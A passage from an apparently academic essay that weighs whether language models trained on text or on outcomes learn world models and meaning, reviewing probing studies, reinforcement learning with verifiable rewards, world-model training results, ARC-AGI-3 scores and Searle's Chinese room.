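A defender of premise 3 can reply that most human writing describes sensible actions, so it may be closer to championship games and shortest routes than to random games and routes. An agent that acts for itself will take wrong turns and see what follows, which gives it the variety that shortest routes lack. This is a good reason to expect learning by acting to work well, but it doesn't show that acting is necessary, because the random-route network learned to recover from detours without taking any turns itself.

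## What text-trained models represent of the real world

Ordinary text is messier than records of board games and taxi routes. People write it for many purposes, leave out what they expect readers to know, and are sometimes wrong. Nobody has a complete set of rules for the real world to check a model against, so researchers have studied parts of it with a known layout, such as colours, compass directions, places and dates.

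### Colours and directions

To most sighted people, orange looks more like red than like green. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models arrange colour words by the same similarities. They used a chart of 330 colour samples that 51 people had named, and a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. To find how a model represents a colour word, they ran the model on 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged its internal activity.

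They then compared 18 common colour words, two at a time. Each pair has one similarity inside the model and another in the colour space. The score, Kendall's τ, measures how often the model and the colour space agree about which of two pairs is more alike:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

At its best layer, BERT, an early language model, had a correlation of 0.24 with the colour space, which means it matched the space on about 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is far from a copy of human colour vision, but it isn't chance either, because shuffling the colours left no significant correlation.

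Simply counting words recovers some of the same structure. One of the study's baselines used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)))

Suppose "red" occurs in 10% of short passages, "sunset" in 1%, and both in 0.4%. If the words were independent, both would occur in only 0.1% of passages. They occur together four times as often as that, so their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. A list of the PMIs between "red" and every word in the vocabulary shows which words tend to appear with it, and researchers can compare two colours by comparing their lists. This method scored up to 0.17, while FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23.

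Abdou and colleagues show that text contains the layout of colours in a form that even crude methods can partly recover. They also conclude that large language models capture the colour space markedly better than simple word counts do, but "markedly" seems too strong. In one test, fastText nearly matched BERT. In the other, which looked for a linear mapping from words to colours, BERT scored 0.76 and the simpler methods scored 0.70 to 0.72.

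Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model can use structure like this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes how they drew small grids out of text characters, marked one position in each, and gave the model a few examples that paired grids with words such as "left" or "northeast". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 then handled direction words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the world.

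The rotation rules out recall. If the examples show that "north" now means the right-hand edge and "east" the bottom edge, then "south" must mean the left-hand edge. Hardly any text uses the word that way, so the model has to work it out from how the four directions relate to each other. When the researchers scrambled the words, leaving no pattern to extend, GPT-3 no longer succeeded.

Patel and Pavlick also asked models for the numerical codes that computers use for colours, again after a few examples. This is weaker evidence, because many web pages list colour names next to their codes.

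### A map and a timeline

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, looked for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the models on the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. They also trained probes to predict the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures' deaths, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

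Even if the model stored only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's location from the true coordinates it trained on, and the map would then come from the probe, not the model. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For the other datasets, they left out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year. The table gives results for the largest model. An item's error is the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so random guessing gives 0.5.

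| Dataset | Variation the probe explains | Error | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 91% | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 86% | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 36% | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 84% | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Art and entertainment | 89% | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 75% | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The timeline loses little accuracy. The world map becomes less accurate but is still far better than chance. The probes usually place a country left out of their training in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. For New York, there is little evidence of a map that extends beyond the boroughs the probe was trained on.

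"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports finding single neurons that track place or time, and changing them in a smaller model. Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. Switching off another made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes there. The model therefore uses some of this information, but these tests don't show that it uses the information as a map, for example to work out which of two cities is closer to a third.

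A common objection is that the map comes from word counts. Writers mention Lyon with Grenoble more often than with Osaka, so anyone who counts how often names occur together can draw a rough map of France without knowing what a city is. Earlier researchers did recover approximate positions this way, although Gurnee and Tegmark point out that that work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and the correlations were fairly weak.

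A map derived from word counts can still be about the world. Writers mention nearby towns together largely because people travel and trade between them, so the counts carry information about distance. Other things affect the counts too. London and New York appear together far more often than their distance would suggest, so a map drawn from counts alone should place them too close together. The objection that the map comes from word counts is therefore best read as a doubt about its accuracy, which researchers can test.

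Gurnee and Tegmark also acknowledge that representations of space and time are ingredients of a world model but do not amount to a causal model of how the world changes.

### Features that people rarely describe

People write much more about colours and cities than about how a thing feels in the hand. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference this makes by comparing models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from two surveys of 829 and 3,500 people. Some ratings concern features that don't depend directly on the senses, such as how emotional a word is. Others concern how strongly people experience something through sight, touch, or movements of the hand or foot.

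The models resembled people most on non-sensory features, less on sensory ones, and hardly at all on motor ones. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that language alone can be enough to learn about domains such as emotion, but gives only limited knowledge of the senses and movement.

Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the team work, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. These differ in much more than whether they trained on images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. Still, the improvement suggests that images may have helped, because it appeared in visual features, where they would be expected to help.

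A related gap appears when models describe abstract ideas. People who list the properties of an abstract noun often mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments with 21 language models and found a large and consistent difference between their answers and people's. Yet a search inside Google's Gemma models found features related to the senses, internal bodily states and social life. The models may represent these aspects of a concept but mention them less readily than people do.

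These studies all measure how closely a model resembles people, not how much it knows about the world. A model could know a bicycle's weight, gears and braking distance and still misjudge how strongly people associate the word "bicycle" with their feet. The low motor scores are a warning sign for premise 3, because handling things teaches people a lot that they never write down. But a rating task doesn't test whether a model can predict what happens when a cyclist brakes.

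### What blind people know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth are a useful comparison, because they learn about some things they can neither see nor safely touch. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to compare animals by size, height, shape, texture and colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, the two groups' answers were similar overall, with notable differences in detail. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

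Most cows weigh more than most bears. The blind participants differed from the sighted ones on how the two animals compare, but it isn't obvious that they knew less about them. Comparisons between language models and human raters have the same problem, since the raters' shared opinion may be wrong.

Other studies also find that blind and sighted people broadly agree but differ in detail. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* asked both groups to act out and describe objects and animals, and found the largest differences for animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups' similarity judgements differed more for pairs of birds or mammals than for pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. Sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, whereas experts rely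 more on behaviour and habitat. The groups may therefore differ partly because they consult different facts.

*Haptic Compensation*, a study of fruit and vegetables, reports that most of the blind participants could name the colours accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting the items into groups. This resembles the Othello networks, which had learned the board but often didn't rely on it in a new task. People who learn a fact from others may not give it the same importance as people who learn it by looking.

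People can infer some of this knowledge without being told it directly. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers, even if nobody has ever described a crow to them. A language model might fill some of the gaps in text in the same way. But blind people can also learn in ways that a text-trained model cannot, such as by feeling an object's size and shape or walking around a cow. Their success shows that people can know much about visible things without sight, but it leaves open whether text would be enough for a learner with no senses at all.

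### Whether text and images lead to the same place

If text and pictures both carry information about the same world, networks trained on either might organise that information in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening as networks become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real things outside.

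Their mathematical argument uses an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one word and exactly one picture. Two words then occur together exactly as often as the two matching pictures do, so the PMI of the words equals the PMI of the pictures. A network that learns to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs will, in the ideal case, represent each item x by a list of numbers f(x) such that

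f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant

The left-hand side measures the similarity of the two representations. Since the PMI values are the same for words and pictures, the similarities are too. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours and found that counting which colours occur together in photographs gives roughly the same layout as text does.

The proof does not cover the real-world case in which one word fits millions of pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph.

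Huh and colleagues tested real networks on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represents as closest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to those ten pictures. The score is the average fraction that matched. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

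### Corrections and larger collections

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks offer more chance matches. Deeper ones contain more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recorded the score that only 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score:

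corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

If the score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17. Scores below the threshold count as zero. After this correction, measures that compare the arrangement of all the items mostly lost their upward trend. For one of them, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. As language models improve, they therefore match vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

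The agreement between vision models and language models may be rather loose. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a steam train may be the only other train, so the two kinds of model can match without agreeing on finer details. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still agreed well in large collections. Agreement between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew when it was measured on the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model group things into similar broad categories but differ within them. For a captioned photograph of a car, for instance, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks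 another caption about the same make.

Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so some disagreement between image and text models is inevitable. Koepke and colleagues therefore tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved with length at first, but stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They conclude that the models organise fine detail differently. This is a serious problem for the claim that all networks converge on one representation. It is a smaller problem for the claim that text can teach a network about the world, because two networks can hold the same information and organise it differently.

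Intervening on a network gives more direct evidence that the shared structure matters. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the change to a network's activity that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They then fitted a single rotation that converts these changes from one network to another, and tested it on words not used in the fitting. In one test, they took the change from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-trained model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model then reported an elephant. When they applied such a change to only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. It almost never did so without the change.

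The vision–language model had trained on text as well as pictures, so the researchers repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never processed text. Changes taken from language models raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own version. Two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, which fits the finding that the agreement is mostly coarse.

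These classifiers also learned from labels people chose. Vision networks trained without labels did not appear to share this structure, even though their activity resembles that of language models in other ways. Some of what text and image networks have in common may therefore come from how people categorize things rather than from the things themselves.

### Missing senses and missing consequences

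Premise 3 is too strong for ordinary text as well as for game records. People's writing contains much of the information about how things in the world relate to each other, such as which colours are alike, which cities are close together and which events came first. Networks trained on text recover a good part of this information without any feedback from the world. The premise is more plausible for things that people seldom put into words, such as how one bird looks compared with another or how a hand moves.

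But models may be able to learn some of what text leaves out without learning from consequences. In Xu and colleagues' study, the models that resembled people more closely on visual features had been trained on images, which a network can learn from without acting. The evidence on visual features therefore favours adding more kinds of data over adding feedback. The case for learning by acting is stronger for motor features, although V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from recordings of movements that people had chosen.

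The studies also share a limitation in that they test for fairly stable facts, such as where cities are, when singers released their songs and which animals are large. A model can represent these facts accurately and still be bad at predicting what will follow from an action. The studies are therefore good evidence that text supplies parts of a world model, but they hardly test for a transition model, which premise 1 requires.

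## Language models trained on outcomes

The studies of places, dates and colours mostly concern what models learn from text, but developers now also train pretrained models with verifiable rewards. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train large reasoning models after pretraining. Premise 4, that language models learn only from what people write or prefer, could still be nearly true of these models if the extra training taught them very little about the world.

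### Several attempts at one problem

The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts that a model makes at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. If attempt i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

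Suppose a model writes four programs for one problem and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The first program has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes the tokens of the first program more probable and those of the others less probable. If three programs had passed, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the failure −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one.

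Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one wrong line makes a program fail, training also makes the program's correct lines slightly less probable. Training can separate good lines from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

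pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the starting model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and a second on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on all their benchmarks. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The starting models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. The researchers read the starting models' correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of those problems, so the models were not just guessing. They concluded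 that a trained model's reasoning abilities come from its starting model and cannot go beyond it.

The losses seem to come from problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group of sampled attempts at such a problem often contains no correct one, so training has nothing to reinforce. A method that kept the model close to its starting point on these problems did better than ordinary GRPO, both with one attempt per problem and with many. The narrowing therefore looks like a fault in the usual method, not a necessary result of training on outcomes.

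A defender of premise 4 could use Yue and colleagues' conclusion to argue that training on outcomes only selects among things the model had already learned from people. But this defence weakens premise 3, because if a model could already solve the problems before it was trained on outcomes, it had learned how from human text, at least in mathematics and programming.

Training can also teach a model something new even when the starting model already contained the solutions. A program that plays Go at random could, by luck, make every move of a champion's game, but AlphaZero still learned something when it stopped playing at random. Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce any correct answer, so they limited themselves to realistic numbers of attempts. Within those limits, a solution that the starting model writes once in 100,000 attempts would almost never appear.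 If training made it appear nine times in ten, the model would, for practical purposes, have learned something new.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a case like this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. A typical puzzle asks for a factory that accepts every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Because the language was new, the pretraining data could not have contained solutions written in it. The starting model, which had four billion weights, solved none of the puzzles in one family in 128 attempts at each.

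Rewarding only complete solutions did not work at first. Every attempt failed, so all the advantages were zero. The researchers began instead by rewarding the fraction of tests that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally wrote a complete solution, so they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly. The trained model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles within the same number of attempts.

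This is good evidence that a language model can learn something from outcomes that it did not learn from human text. Nobody gave the model a solution to imitate, although people designed the partial credit. In other tests, which used simulations of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations, but did badly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

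Adding examples from a stronger model can have a similar effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. They gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these and then trained it on outcomes, repeating the process three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. Much of the gain may come from the worked solutions, since Yue and colleagues had also found that models can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger model.

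Researchers disagree about whether outcome training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained a model on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could then solve larger puzzles and find solutions with structures it had not practised. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed at problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. Models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reward to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen none did not improve. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome training can fail on very simple combinations if the starting model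 is poor. These results fit Patel's view that learning from outcomes works best after learning from people.

### What a final reward leaves out

All these studies measure whether a model gets the right answer, which it can do without a better transition model. Many of the problems have no environment. A mathematics problem, for example, does not change while the model works on it, so the model takes no actions whose effects it could learn to predict.

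Even where there is an environment, the reward does not reflect most of what happens in it. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent that has to find a knife and put it in the right place might enter "go to countertop 1" and then read a list of what is there, such as forks, a mug and a spatula. Each step gives it some information about where people keep things. But if it has not finished the task within 30 steps, its reward is zero, whether it checked sensible places in a bad order or walked in circles.

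A correct outcome also doesn't guarantee that the model's written reasoning affected its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on 19 of 40 tasks, the final answer depended less on the written reasoning after outcome training than before. A model trained on outcomes may therefore write a prediction and then choose its action for some other reason.

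### Rewarding correct predictions

Developers can also train a model to predict the results of its actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that success at a task is easy to define as a reward, but a good prediction has no single standard. The reward might depend on how closely the words of the prediction match those of the actual result, or on whether both would lead an agent to the same decision. The second kind of reward ignores details that don't affect the decision, such as the colour of a mug when the agent is looking for a knife.

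Kai Zhang and colleagues' *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) starts from a record of an expert doing a task. At each step, the model tries some alternative actions and the environment returns their results. The model then learns to predict these results and to imitate the expert. Yu and colleagues, who compared several methods of this kind, quote the original ALFWorld scores, in which adding prediction to imitation raised success from 78.1% to 82.8% on familiar tasks and from 64.1% to 70.3% on unfamiliar ones. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison, overall success rose only from 82.5% to 83.1%, which is within the error margins.

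Meta's Code World Model (2025) applies the idea to programming, where an action could be running one line of code and the result could be the new values of the program's variables. Yu and colleagues group it with methods in which a single model learns both to predict an environment and to act in it.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVR-World* that a world model should predict the correct state, but the usual training teaches it to reproduce the exact next tokens. They instead score the finished prediction, for example by its accuracy, and use that score as a verifiable reward. They report substantial gains over the usual training in text games, web navigation and robot manipulation. The method trains a separate world model, which another system can use to plan or to test policies, so the results don't show that the same training would help a model act.

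Yu and colleagues' own method uses one model for both jobs. The model first acts in the environment, and the researchers record each situation, action and result. In training, the model receives a situation and an action, reasons about them, and predicts the result, ŝ. An embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers E that reflects its meaning, then compares the prediction with the actual result, s:

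reward = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < threshold, otherwise 0

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A prediction can earn the reward without matching the wording, so "there is a fork on the counter" might count as correct when the actual text is "you see a fork 2". The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, starting from a model with seven billion weights, and on τ²-Bench, starting from one with eight billion. In τ²-Bench, an agent helps simulated customers with problems such as a phone that has no signal. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

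| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Reproducing the exact text of results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Reward for predicting results | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for predicting results, then for completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

People who did not know which model had made a prediction judged 11% of the model's ALFWorld predictions correct before training and 67% afterwards. On τ²-Bench the figure rose from 13% to 61%. This is direct evidence that recorded consequences can improve a language model's transition model, though much of the "world" in τ²-Bench is another language model playing the customer.

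The task comparison gives less support to the idea that good predictions lead to good actions. On ALFWorld, rewarding the agent for completing tasks helped far more than rewarding it for prediction, although prediction was still useful as preparation. Training on exact text used the same records of consequences as the prediction reward, but it made the agent worse than no training. So what a model learns depends on how the training uses consequences as well as on whether it has access to them.

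*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes similar training for agents that use a computer. In one example, the trained model predicted that changing one setting on a mail server would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults that setting. The model then changed a different setting. Across all steps where a model wrote down a prediction, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. The trained model may have made predictions at different steps, so the two figures don't necessarily cover equally hard cases.

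### Better predictions without better actions

An audit of this kind of training, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, casts doubt on the explanation for its success. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the same seven-billion-weight model with a GRPO method based on Yu and colleagues' but varied the reward. One version was rewarded for matching what really happened. Another was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different moment, so it learned false consequences. A third got a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss. The table gives the results on ALFWorld, where the agent could choose from a list of permitted actions. A separate language model judged the predictions.

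| Reward | Correct predictions | Tasks completed on a single attempt | Tasks completed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on false consequences made the model's predictions much worse, but it still produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement on single attempts that training on true consequences did. Even training on coin tosses produced almost three-quarters of it. When the researchers removed the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true consequences completed fewer tasks than either of the other two trained models.

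The models' actions did not always match their predictions. In one episode, a model trained on false consequences wrote that heating an apple in the microwave would not work, considered the stove, and then used the microwave anyway, which worked. All the trained models compared more possible actions before choosing one, and the share of steps they spent repeating themselves in loops fell from 24.7% without training to between 2% and 3%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better exploration, which a model can acquire without learning anything about how kitchens work.

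These results conflict with Yu and colleagues' format-only control, which barely improved on no training, possibly because nearly every attempt in the control had the right format. All the rewards in a group would then have been equal, so the model would hardly have changed. Coin-toss rewards usually differ within a group, so they would still change the model. If this is right, the format-only control was too weak to rule out the effects that Che and colleagues found. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and both ALFWorld results come from one small model. Yu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at turning what they had learned about τ²-Bench into successful actions, so a larger model might also benefit more from accurate feedback.

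The audit gives more support to the claim that consequences improve a world model. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments, training on true results raised the accuracy of predictions from 36.7% to 71.7%. Training on coin tosses lowered it slightly, to 33.9%, and training on mismatched results lowered it to 10.1%. The model needed true information about consequences to learn to predict them. Yet it completed only 1.7% of tasks on a single attempt, up from 0.7% before training.

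### Games without instructions

The environments in these studies contain kitchens, phones and other things that people often write about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a better test of whether a system can learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does and how to win.

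People can solve all of the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported a score of 0.37% for the best AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a revision in April gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives two scores for Astra on the same day, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

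These scores make it hard to argue that a system built on a language model cannot learn how a new world works. A player that wins an unfamiliar game probably has some idea of what its actions will do, but we can't tell from the score alone how accurate that idea is or whether the player could use it for other goals.

However, the scores don't show which training signal was responsible. Models like these have learned from human text, human preferences and outcomes, and their developers may also have given them practice at similar games. Astra gained 37 points from a change in the surrounding software, with no change to the model, so none of these signals explains the difference between its two scores. Supporters of Sutton's view can point out that the model has to act to discover the rules, but it may have learned how to experiment from records of other agents, as the network in the five-variable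 study did.

### The missing experiment

To find out what training on outcomes adds, researchers would need to train copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and updates. Raters would judge each of the first copy's actions before its consequences were known. The second copy would get rewards for succeeding at the task, and the third for correctly predicting the result of each action. The fourth would get random rewards, since Che and colleagues have shown how much a model can change even when rewards carry no information. The researchers would then test how well each copy predicted the effects of actions in new situations, including actions that had been useless for the training tasks. They would also alter each copy's internal representations to check that it used them to choose actions.

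Preferences can pass on what raters know about the world, so a fair test of premise 3 would need both informed and uninformed raters. For a repair plan, the informed raters might be engineers who can often foresee whether it will work, and the uninformed raters might be people who judge only how professional it sounds.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Che and colleagues come closest, because they held the model and the training procedure fixed and measured both predictions and actions, but none of their models learned from preferences or from success at the tasks. Yu and colleagues compared rewards for success and for prediction, but measured predictive accuracy only before and after the prediction training. The *RLHS* experiment with shopping assistants compared ratings given before and after a simulated outcome, but mainly tested honesty and customer satisfaction.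 Che and colleagues also cite Gupta and colleagues (2025), who first trained models to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. The more accurately a probe could then read that state, the more the models gained from later training with GRPO. This suggests that a better world model can make outcome training more effective, which is the reverse of the order in premise 2.

The existing results give some reason to expect the third copy to have the best transition model, because only that copy would get feedback on its predictions. It is harder to guess whether the second would do much better than the first. If it did not, observing consequences would matter more than succeeding or failing, and researchers who relied on premise 2's appeal to survival would focus on the wrong part of experience.

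## Whether text alone can give words a meaning

Even the missing experiment would not settle whether a system understands the words it uses. According to premise 5, understanding requires a kind of contact with the world that comes from learning from outcomes. Philosophers and linguists argued decades before ChatGPT that symbols alone are not enough for understanding, but they disagree about what kind of contact is missing.

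Meaning might require a causal link between a word and the thing it stands for. Someone who knows of Aristotle only from books has such a link, because the name reached them through a chain of writers that began with people who had met him. Meaning might instead require sensory experience of at least some of the things that words stand for, or it might require acting and finding out what happens. World feedback is necessary for understanding only if such action is. Sensory experience and action can occur separately. Held and Hein's passive kitten saw a great deal but hardly acted, while a program that runs commands on a computer acts without eyes or ears.

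### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) responded to researchers who claimed that some programs literally understood short stories because they could answer questions about them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so.

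Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. By following the rules, he works out which Chinese symbols to hand back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. People outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

- If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
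- Searle could run any such program by hand.
- He would still not understand a word of Chinese.

It follows that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. The argument doesn't depend on how the program came about, so it applies equally to a network that learned Chinese by trial and error.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scrap paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He added that the only support for the reply is that the system gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

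The second point is fair, but the first assumes that no part of a person can understand something the person doesn't, which Searle's critics deny. Suppose the rulebook were Othello-GPT, written out as arithmetic. Searle would multiply lists of numbers and produce legal moves without knowing that he was playing a game. A researcher could still find the state of the board in his worksheets, and changing the numbers for one disc would change his next move to fit the altered board. His ignorance is therefore poor evidence about what the calculation represents. Searle could reply that the board exists only for the researcher, since he holds that a computer's symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it.

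The robot reply adds contact with the world by having the computer control a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can do something like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he receives would come from the camera, and some of those he hands back would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would still be matching symbols by their shapes.

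In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2024) thinks this answer fails. A program can run on any hardware, including Searle, but seeing and moving are physical processes and not just computations, so he can't become the robot in the way he can become the program. The camera and legs remain outside him, so he can no longer claim to contain the whole system. This weakens Searle's position but doesn't show that the robot understands anything.

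Searle's argument supports none of the three requirements. His robot is causally linked to the world through a camera and moving limbs, and he denies that it understands. He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, and he leaves open whether other materials, perhaps those found in Martians, could have the same powers. If he is right, a language model trained on outcomes understands no more than one trained on text, so a defender of premise 5 can't use his argument. Ma and Narayanan hold that interaction with an environment solves the problem of the Chinese room, but their position is close to the robot reply, and they don't address Searle's answer to that reply.

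### The dictionary with no way out

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) poses the related problem of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He considers this difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language.

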